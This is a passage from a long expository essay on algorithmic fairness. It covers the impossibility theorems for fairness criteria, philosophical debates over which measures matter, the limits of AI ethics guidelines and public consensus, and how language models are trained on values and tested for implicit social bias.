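While Chouldechova's result concerns flags, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. It considers three conditions: calibration in the strict sense within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

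The reasoning is short. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it, both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

A base rate of 50% requires $x = 1 - y$, and a base rate of 20% requires $x = (1-y)/4$. Both equations can hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction.

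When base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold at once, but they do not have to. Giving everyone the same score satisfies all three but cannot distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can almost meet the three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

Demographic parity also conflicts with each of the others when base rates differ, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show. If calibrated scores average 50% in one group and 20% in the other, they can't have the same distribution in both. The conflict with equalised odds appears when the selection rates are written out. Let TPR be the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. In the two invented groups, equal selection rates would require

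$$0.5\,\text{TPR} + 0.5\,\text{FPR} = 0.2\,\text{TPR} + 0.8\,\text{FPR}$$

This is true only if TPR equals FPR, in which case a flag carries no information about the person.

All of this had precedents before 2016. Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s, and showed that these definitions could not all hold at once.

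### What the results of 2026 add

The earlier theorems rule out perfect agreement between the criteria. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much disagreement must remain. They assume a yes-or-no outcome, two groups, and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. Then

$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \text{MSE} \times \big[\Pr(A = a \mid Y = 1) - \Pr(A = a \mid Y = 0)\big]$$

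Here $\delta_B$ is the gap in scores between members of the two groups who have the same outcome, and $\delta_C$ is the gap in outcomes between members who have the same score. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to gaps where there are many people and both groups are well represented. MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

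In the two groups of 1,000, flagged people have an 80% chance of the outcome and unflagged people about 11%. Using these probabilities as scores gives an MSE of 0.118. The group with the higher base rate makes up 71% of the people with the outcome and 38% of those without it, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is about 0.118 × 0.33 = 0.039. The unequal false positive rates account for 41% of this. The remaining 59% comes from unflagged people, of whom 20% have the outcome in one group and 5% in the other. Predictive parity applies only to flagged people, so it does not constrain this part.

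A designer can shift the total from one kind of unfairness to another, but can reduce it only by making better predictions. In experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and to increase the total, because they made the predictions less accurate. Accuracy and fairness are therefore not always at odds, contrary to a common view. The total can be misleading, though, because a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. Calculating it also means treating the recorded outcomes as accurate, which is a serious limitation where arrests are used as a measure of crime.

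The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity rather than yes or no. Suppose, in an example adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, that overpayments are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and that an office knows only whether each one is above £500. It predicts £750 for those above and £250 for those below. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and Group B makes up the rest, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of overpayments. The average overpayment is then £700 in Group A and £300 in Group B. Yet people with the same prediction owe the same on average in both groups, and people who owe the same amount get the same prediction. Real groups will rarely be this similar within each half.

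Matsui Smola and Smola ask whether a system that meets every fairness criterion on a list is therefore fair. In their framework, each criterion requires some average to be equal in two groups. Two groups can have the same average income and the same share of people earning over £30,000, yet differ in the share earning over £50,000. If a criterion for that share is added to the list, the groups can still differ elsewhere. They prove that as long as the two groups' data differ at all, a system that meets every criterion on a finite list will violate some other criterion. This is true even when base rates are equal.

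The proof is sound, but it uses a very demanding definition of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts as unfair. Many differences, such as one in average height, may not matter to anyone. A regulator who cares about a limited set of measures can check them all. The remaining difference may also be tiny. On the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure once the two most informative criteria were accounted for. Those criteria came from a statistical analysis of the data rather than from any list of moral concerns.

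Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop an assumption that the older theorems share, namely that base rates stay fixed whatever the institution does. In their model, people decide whether to obey a rule, such as declaring all their income, knowing that an algorithm will then judge them from imperfect evidence. A person complies if

$$r\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \ge c$$

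where $r$ is the value of a favourable decision and $c$ is the cost of complying. TPR and FPR are now the chances of a favourable decision for people who comply and for people who do not. The base rate of compliance thus depends on the algorithm and on the stakes.

Suppose the algorithm passes 80% of people who comply and 30% of people who do not, in both groups, and a pass is worth £200. Complying then brings an expected gain of £100. In group X the cost of complying averages zero, with a standard deviation of £100, so 84% comply. The cost is negative for some people because they would pay to stay honest. In group Y the costs are £100 higher, so only 50% comply. Error rates are equal, so equalised odds holds, but predictive parity fails because 93% of those who pass in group X have complied, compared with 73% in group Y. If the institution makes a pass worth £400 to members of group Y, 84%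 of them comply too, and both measures hold.

The drawback is that the same decision is worth twice as much to one group as to the other. Penn and Patty show that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the board. In other cases equal stakes can work, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. They note that fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision. Scaling a fine to race, however, would plainly be direct discrimination. The model also requires that people can anticipate the algorithm and change their behaviour, and that the institution knows enough about their costs to set the stakes. It therefore fits tax compliance better than a medical diagnosis or a criminal record, which nobody can change in response to a score.

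### Which measures matter morally

If the criteria can't all hold, someone has to decide which of them fairness requires. A judge who sees a score wants to know what it means, while a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely he is to be flagged anyway.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that this difference counts against Northpointe. Predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how people treat one another. Hellman favours comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which shows how a tool's mistakes are divided between harming people who are not dangerous and releasing people who are. In effect, COMPAS leaned towards caution with black defendants, whose false positive rate was 1.6 times their false negative rate, and towards leniency with white defendants,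 whose false positive rate was half their false negative rate.

But beliefs and actions are hard to separate, because a judge detains people based on what she believes about them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, anyone using the score has a reason to treat the two groups differently. An uncalibrated score therefore encourages the kind of unequal treatment that Hellman wants to prevent. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) ties both measures to people's interests. Under certain conditions, equal error rates amount to freedom from envy between groups, and predictive parity to freedom from prejudice.

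Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. She is right to be cautious, because error rates also depend on a factor that may involve no unfairness.

Suppose a court knows each person's true risk of committing a crime and believes that the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining somebody. Corbett-Davies and Goel's reasoning implies that it should detain everyone whose risk is at least 50%. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 have a risk of 60% and 500 a risk of 20%. In a second group of 1,000, 200 have a risk of 60% and 800 a risk of 20%. The court applies the same threshold to everybody, so it detains 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second. The false positive rate, which is the share of people who would not have committed a crime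 but are detained, is 33% in the first group (200 of 600) and 11% in the second (80 of 720).

In this example, the court treats equally risky people the same, whichever group they belong to. The false positive rates differ because more of one group's members lie above the threshold. To equalise the rates, the court would have to detain 200 people with a 20% risk or release 333 people with a 60% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that error rates are a poor measure of fairness, and that the theorems mostly show conflicts between flawed criteria.

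One alternative is to apply a single threshold to the best available estimates of risk. This assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever the defendant is, which its proponents admit may be false. Detaining black defendants might do more social harm, for example, which could justify a different threshold. The approach also depends on accurate estimates, and arrest records make their accuracy doubtful for minor crimes. Some developers try to avoid this problem by predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less distorted.

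The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more general argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Everybody in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the score, and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions from the information available. With the following coins, the results would on average be:

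| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and Hellman's error-ratio parity, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden thinks it is still obviously fair, so none of these criteria can be necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only standard criterion that his case does not rule out as necessary. The algorithm could give the room-mates equal error rates by giving everyone a score of 50%, but only because it would then ignore the labels.

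Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that Hedden's case omits the most troubling aspect of predicting human behaviour. A defendant's score, like Eric Loomis's, reflects what other people did, whereas a coin's label describes that coin. They argue that criteria unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), Benjamin Eva looked instead for a statistical criterion that Hedden's case does not refute. He proposed that the gap between two groups' average scores should match the gap between their base rates. Hedden's rooms meet this criterion because both gaps are zero.

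A variation on the example shows why the first reply is persuasive. Suppose that the ten coins marked 60% in Room B are really five at 90% and five at 30%, and whoever printed the labels did not bother to distinguish them. The labels are still calibrated, because on average six of the ten coins land heads. But five people are predicted to get heads when their chance is only 30%, and they can fairly complain that the labelling was careless. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that does this on purpose. It scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, so that it can refuse loans to creditworthy minority applicants in riskier areas. Its scores are still calibrated if minority and majority applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood.

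This is consistent with Hedden's argument, since he claimed only that the other criteria are unnecessary, not that calibration is enough. But it shows why an auditor should still look at error rates. A gap may arise because the groups have different risks, as in the court with perfect information, or because the institution has collected worse information about one group. The auditor can't tell which from the gap alone, and so has to check whether better features would separate the people whom the score lumps together. For this reason, Hellman prefers to let a tool use race when deciding which other information to rely on. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones, and a tool that knew a defendant's race could use it only for white defendants. She argues that American law leaves more room for this than most developers assume.

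### Looking beyond the decision

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in public policy, argued in 2022 that the dilemma comes from looking only at the moment of decision. Anyone who asks how a court should sort today's defendants treats as fixed both the conditions that made the groups' base rates differ and what happens to a person with a high score. Green thinks a model can pass a fairness test on these terms and still make oppression worse. He wants reformers to address the inequalities behind the scores and the harm the decisions cause.

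Chouldechova's paper contains a formula that supports part of his case. Suppose that defendants with a flag spend $t_{\max}$ days in jail and the rest spend $t_{\min}$. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between group $a$ and group $b$ is

$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min}) \times (\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b)$$

If a high-risk flag added 30 days in jail, then at the COMPAS error rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 days longer in jail than their white counterparts. If it added three days, the difference would be about 15 hours. If a flag brought only a text message about the court date and a free bus ticket, the false positive rates would be just as unequal, but the mistakes would do defendants almost no harm. Chouldechova notes that some American courts already use risk scores to choose whom to support, in which case a high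 score may be a benefit.

Green does not dispute the theorems. His reforms would take years, and judges have to decide whom to release in the meantime. Some institutions also cannot lower the stakes of their decisions. A transplant service with one liver and two patients has to turn one of them away, and that patient's loss is the same however the service computed the score.

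## What ethical consensus settles and what it leaves open

An institution that cannot meet every fairness criterion at once must choose among them, and it may hope to justify its choice by appealing to values everyone already shares. Such values exist, at least in writing.

### Counting the guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents in which companies, governments, charities and professional bodies set out ethical principles for AI. Nearly nine in ten appeared after 2016. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only six mentioned solidarity, and no principle appeared in all 84.

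Later counts found similar results. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 principles, the most common of which were much the same as before. They also cite a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues that found fairness or non-discrimination in all 36 of its documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now lists more than 800 AI policy initiatives, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), yet neither regulators nor scientists have produced a universal standard for fair AI.

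The count for fairness is high partly because Jobin and colleagues defined the category broadly. They put a document under "justice and fairness" if it used any of a long list of terms, including consistency, equality, diversity, redress and distribution. A bank that promised consistent treatment and a trade union that wanted the profits of AI shared out would both count. The researchers themselves report that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out.

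Corrêa and colleagues give examples of the different meanings of fairness. The Internet Society connects it with social and economic opportunities for all, while New Zealand's AI Forum connects it with AI that does not unjustly harm people. A lending program that wronged no applicant but gave no loans in a poor town might meet the AI Forum's standard but not the Internet Society's. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights organisations drafted, defines discrimination at length under international law, but most other documents use the word without defining it.

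The documents also differ on who should benefit from AI, with some companies stressing their customers and other issuers naming humanity or even "all sentient creatures". Corrêa and colleagues found that governments mentioned transparency most often (in 89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society organisations fairness (88.2%). Guidelines seldom explain what to do when principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but that people given control over their data can refuse to be included. A hospital could face this problem when checking its model on a small ethnic minority.

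Most of these documents came from rich countries. More than a third of the 84 came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an African or South American country. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, examined seven prominent statements and found that the writers mostly treated ethics as a matter for experts to solve through better design. The statements gave little sense that anyone might limit the technology or decide not to build it. Greene and colleagues illustrate this omission with facial recognition, which was less accurate for black people. Microsoft presented better accuracy across skin tones as a gain for inclusion, while the technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests it would serve to make machines reliable at identifying black people.

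### From an agreed norm to a program

The difficulty these documents raise can be put as an argument:

1. People agree on a norm in words, such as "treat people fairly".
2. A computer needs one exact specification.
3. Several exact specifications fit the words.
4. Those specifications treat groups differently.
5. Agreement on the norm therefore does not justify the specification that somebody chose.

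Guidelines are weak evidence that people agree, because they show what organisations are willing to publish. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 members of the American public. Participants read about an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview or helped courts choose whom to release on bail. Some read that it was equally likely to recommend similar people regardless of their group ("fair"). Others read that it favoured members of groups that had suffered discrimination ("affirmative"), or members of groups that past decisions had favoured ("discriminatory"). A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. The descriptions did not use the three labels or name any group.

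Participants rated the fair algorithm highly and the discriminatory one poorly, whatever their politics, race or gender. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it about as well as the fair one, and conservatives about as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, the clear split was by race. Participants who were not white rated the affirmative algorithm about as well as the fair one, while white participants rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one. Telling people beforehand that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust made no significant difference.

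Participants agreed much more than they disagreed. The type of algorithm accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings, whereas its interaction with politics or race accounted for about 2%. Participants also endorsed a specific rule, not just the word "fair", since the fair algorithm obeyed a ban on direct discrimination. But the description stipulated which people had similar qualifications or criminal records, and in practice people often disagree about that, as they did over the college applicants who scored 580 and 640.

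An institution can partly avoid having to write one exact specification. A hospital's program could show doctors two lists of patients, one ranked by predicted cost and the other by predicted illness, and let them choose. It could also draw lots among the patients who appear on only one list. Only the parts of a decision that an institution automates therefore have to be specified exactly. Mixing two criteria still requires an exact specification, because somebody has to set the weights.

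Even if only one specification of fairness is right, general agreement on fairness does not identify it. Someone persuaded by Hedden's coin example may hold that unequal error rates have nothing to do with fairness, and that critics of COMPAS who appealed to them misunderstood the concept. That view may be correct, but the case for it rests on Hedden's argument, which many people reject, and not on everyone's support for fairness.

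The specifications do not always treat groups differently, and an institution can check whether they do by running them on the same records before it adopts one. Suppose a charity has 20 grants for 100 applicants and cannot decide whether "the neediest" means those with the lowest income or those with the least savings. If both rankings put the same 20 people at the top, the charity can award the grants without settling the matter. With the American hospital software, however, changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest scorers.

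For most of the systems that people argue about, an official cannot defend a program as fair just by saying that everybody believes in fairness. The agreed norm does exclude many specifications, since no sensible reading of "treat people fairly" allows 15 points off for a non-European name. A vote in parliament, a good argument or the consent of the people affected might still justify a particular specification.

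### Why people share words and not meanings

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) distinguished two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera mean the same thing by those words, so they can examine the paint. People who disagree about whether it is a work of art may have no shared test. Gallie thought such disputes persist when applying a concept implies praise and people rank the concept's several parts differently. He imagined a sports championship awarded to the team that plays best, rather than the one that scores most. Supporters who value speed and those who value accuracy can then each sincerely call their own team the champions.

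Fairness fits this description. Calling a decision fair praises it, so people do not want to give up the word. Fairness also combines consistency, need, merit and making up for past wrongs, which people weigh differently. Gallie believed that people could argue rationally about contested concepts and that rivalry could improve each side's version. He did not conclude that every use of such a concept is equally good. Some disputes about algorithms are factual instead. Arithmetic can show whether COMPAS had equal false positive rates, and medical records can show whether the cost of care tracks illness.

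In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people cooperate without settling such disputes. They often agree at one level of abstraction while disagreeing at another. The drafters of a constitution may all support equality but disagree about affirmative action. People can also agree on a specific measure for different reasons, such as protecting an endangered species because they care about God's creation or because they care about tourism. Sunstein considered it useful to leave these disagreements unspoken, because doing so lets people act together and spares those who lose a particular case from hearing that their deepest beliefs are wrong.

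AI guidelines are abstract agreements, while the charity's list of 20 names is an agreement on a particular result. Judges can leave an abstract agreement incomplete for decades because they decide one case at a time and only have to say what that case requires. As Citron pointed out, a program's rules cannot be left open in this way, so a programmer has to fill the gaps left by the vague wording that made a guideline easy to sign.

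### A consensus can be prejudiced

The faults discussed so far arose in translating a norm into code. Sometimes the norm itself is at fault, and a program that implements it correctly still discriminates.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game about a driverless car that is about to crash for *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Players chose which of two groups the car should kill, and the scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The game collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points. Players had a weaker but clear preference for sparing athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

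Almost half a million players gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of the preferences reversed when players were grouped by any of these characteristics. By this measure, even the preference for sparing people of higher status had broad support. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to spare executives would follow popular opinion accurately but discriminate against the poor, and measuring social status better would only make that discrimination more precise.

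Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken the opposite view in 2017, calling for a ban on any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues accept that governments need not follow the public here, but warn that officials who give children no priority must be ready to explain themselves when a car kills one. Other researchers have proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's answers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. St George's made a similar mistake when it used its selectors' past judgements as the measure of a good applicant.

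The worldwide figures also hide differences in how strongly people hold the preferences. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found western, eastern and southern clusters. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) collects the scores of four countries, on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest:

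| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's zero means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more people, not that they wanted more people to die. The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. Still, the differences matter for a program. If a car must hit either one child or two pensioners, its program must specify how much weight to give youth relative to the number of people saved. Knowing that most people favour saving the young and saving more people does not determine that weight.

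### A majority can outvote the people affected

Even if a norm is decent and the public's opinion of a program is well informed, the result may still be unfair because of who decided. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of whom receive welfare benefits. The council holds a vote on replacing its caseworkers with a program that is faster and cheaper but wrongly rejects more claims.

| | For the program | Against | Total |
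|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 520 | 280 | 800 |
| All | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The program wins with 56% of the vote, although 80% of the claimants oppose it. If all 200 claimants had voted against it, it would still have won by 520 to 480. Voting also doesn't measure how much each person stands to lose. If the program saves every adult £20 a year in tax but wrongly deprives ten more claimants of £3,000 each, the town gains £20,000 and those ten people lose £30,000.

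Real opinions differ less sharply than those in this example. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 987 Americans compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5% to 30% more false rejections. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group (welfare claimants or non-claimants) would.

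On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. But claimants were 5.9 points less willing than others to let the program decide. About a fifth of the participants were claimants, so the average for the whole population is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that followed the average would in effect be following the people who do not claim. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everyone concerned.

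Well-meaning non-claimants cannot simply imagine what claimants want. In the American study, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 6.4 points. In the British study, which concerned Universal Credit, their guesses were still 4.2 points too high, even though Dong and colleagues paid for accurate ones. Having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference. British claimants guessed the non-claimants' views almost exactly. Results were more mixed in the third study, in which Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Non-claimants misjudged how much claimants cared about speed, but claimants made the larger error about how much the other group cared about accuracy.

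These results support asking claimants directly, and Dong and colleagues want claimants involved in designing such systems. The results do not show that claimants should have a veto, since other residents pay for the benefits and may need them one day, and most public rules displease the people they restrict. Claimants have a stronger case than motorists who dislike speed cameras, because the program's mistakes affect people who are entitled to the money. The council could count the votes of claimants and other residents separately, or give claimants seats on the body that approves the program. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, objected to that city's fraud model.

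### What the defenders of consensus can claim

In "The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus" (1987), John Rawls argued that people with different religions and philosophies could endorse the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Christian who believes that everyone is equal before God and an atheist who believes in human rights can both condemn the program at St George's. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce, because neither side is waiting for a chance to abandon it. But Rawls meant agreement on a worked-out conception of justice, and the fact that guidelines use the same heading does not show that their writers agree on such a conception.

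Agreement on clear wrongs is easier to demonstrate. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 193 countries have backed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and that the European Union has prohibited social scoring by law. Participants in the study by Lima and colleagues condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged, whatever their own politics. When every reasonable reading of a norm leads to the same conclusion, nobody needs to choose between readings. However, UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, and real systems rarely come with a description of whom they favour. Participants could condemn the algorithm because the researchers had told them what it did, whereas journalists had to obtain and test Rotterdam's model to find out.

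People who disagree about fairness may still agree on how to choose a measure of it. Someone who loses under a procedure she accepts has a reason to put up with the result, which an appeal to fairness alone does not give her. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that a system's documentation record both the fairness measure and the reasons for choosing it. That would give critics something specific to dispute. Some developers of language models have gone further and invited the public to help write the principles their models follow.

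But procedures also leave questions open. "Consult the people affected" is itself a norm stated in words, and somebody must decide whom to invite and whether they may do more than advise. In the invented town, the program passes if the council counts all the votes together but fails if it requires a majority in each group. Consultation can also have no effect, as when patients warned the British transplant service about its five-year cap and nothing changed.

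The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's "Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI" (2019) is the best-known case against relying on principles. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which are just as vague. Mittelstadt argued that the medical principles work tolerably well because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-standing professional norms and tested ways of putting principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies if they fail. In his view, AI developers lack all of these.

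Later evidence mostly supports him. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of their documents included guidance with no legal force, and only about 2% offered practical tools. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with people who build AI systems, one of whom said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". Many used no fairness measures or substituted ordinary performance figures. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) adds that units of a single company may interpret the same fairness principle differently.

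Elizabeth Seger, an AI governance researcher, replied to such criticism in "In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance" (2022). She conceded that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argued that they can gradually change the culture in which developers work. She may be right, although the interviews suggest that this change is still incomplete.

Medicine's principles did not keep the race coefficient out of kidney tests, but once doctors changed their minds, medical institutions could replace the formula and order hospitals to make amends. Software developers have no professional body with that kind of power.

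## Language models trained on agreed values

The developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, try to build shared values into the software. Most want a model to treat people fairly whatever their race or sex. They cannot write that as a line of code, so they have to teach it through the text, ratings and written principles they train the model on.

### Text, ratings and written principles

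A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. It picks up the associations in that text, including prejudiced ones. Developers filter the text for quality, and the filters discard some people's writing more often than others'. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

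Preference training then steers the model towards answers that people like. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had done this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors compared different answers to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. If two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

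$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

OpenAI then adjusted the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In another case of operationalisation, "a good answer" had become "an answer these raters would choose". OpenAI had selected the raters, about 40 contractors, partly for how well their judgements matched its own researchers', but they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

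An invented example shows what happens to the disagreement. Asked about a religious festival, a model can give answer A or answer B. Of the raters, 80% prefer A. The other 20% belong to the religion, find A insulting and prefer B. The scores that fit these votes best differ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the model gave both answers equally often before training, the ideal result of training is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

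where $\pi$ is how often the model gives an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ the model gives A four times as often as B, in line with the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A about a million times as often, so the believers' preferred answer disappears even though the raters recorded their objection accurately. Hiring twice as many raters in the same proportions would change nothing. The developer could give the believers' votes more weight on this question, but would then have to decide which groups have a special claim on which questions.

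The reward model can also give text a lower score because of its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on average on texts in African American English and often scored the mainstream variety higher.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method in 2022 that replaces many of the ratings with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and a reward model learns from those comparisons. Under one principle that Anthropic published in 2023, adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the model should choose the response that is least racist and sexist, and least discriminatory on grounds including language.

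Anybody can read and dispute such a list, unlike the votes of 40 contractors. But the principle does not define discrimination, so the model has to apply the word using what it learned from its original training text. Old associations from that text can therefore affect how it follows the new rule.

### Models that pass the explicit tests

Preference training has made models good at avoiding openly prejudiced answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that when questions invited a stereotype without supplying evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked enough information. They then tested for bias less directly by adapting psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Many people respond faster when the pairings match a stereotype, even if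 they reject it. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so the researchers gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels beside each word.

In one run, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" beside 14 school subjects. It put "boy" beside five of the seven sciences and "girl" beside five of the seven arts and humanities. The score adds the share of "girl" subjects that were arts or humanities to the share of "boy" subjects that were sciences, and subtracts 1:

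$$\text{bias} = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", a score of 1.

In a second test, the models made decisions. GPT-4, for example, wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes with more than 33,000 prompts, and both tests found bias on 19 of the 21. The decisions were less biased than the word associations, but the two were linked. In GPT-4, a rise in the association score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would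 turn an even chance into a 73% chance.

The word test is the weaker evidence, because it makes the model pick a label for every word and because "black" and "white" have meanings unrelated to people. A model could link "black" with "tragic" because people write about black days. The decisions are harder to explain away, though they depended on the format. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it agreed about 91% of the time that a female student should study science. Bai and colleagues do not want to remove all such associations from models, since a model that did not know a stereotype could not recognise it.

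Some newer models do much better on the word test if they first write out their reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated it for 15 of the stereotypes, mostly on models from 2025, and found these average scores:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
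| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, while for GPT they had to compare two models. Reasoning did not weaken associations that had nothing to do with social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and bad events. One likely explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply what its developers taught it about stereotypes. Apsel and Jones caution that a model may score better on this task and still discriminate elsewhere.

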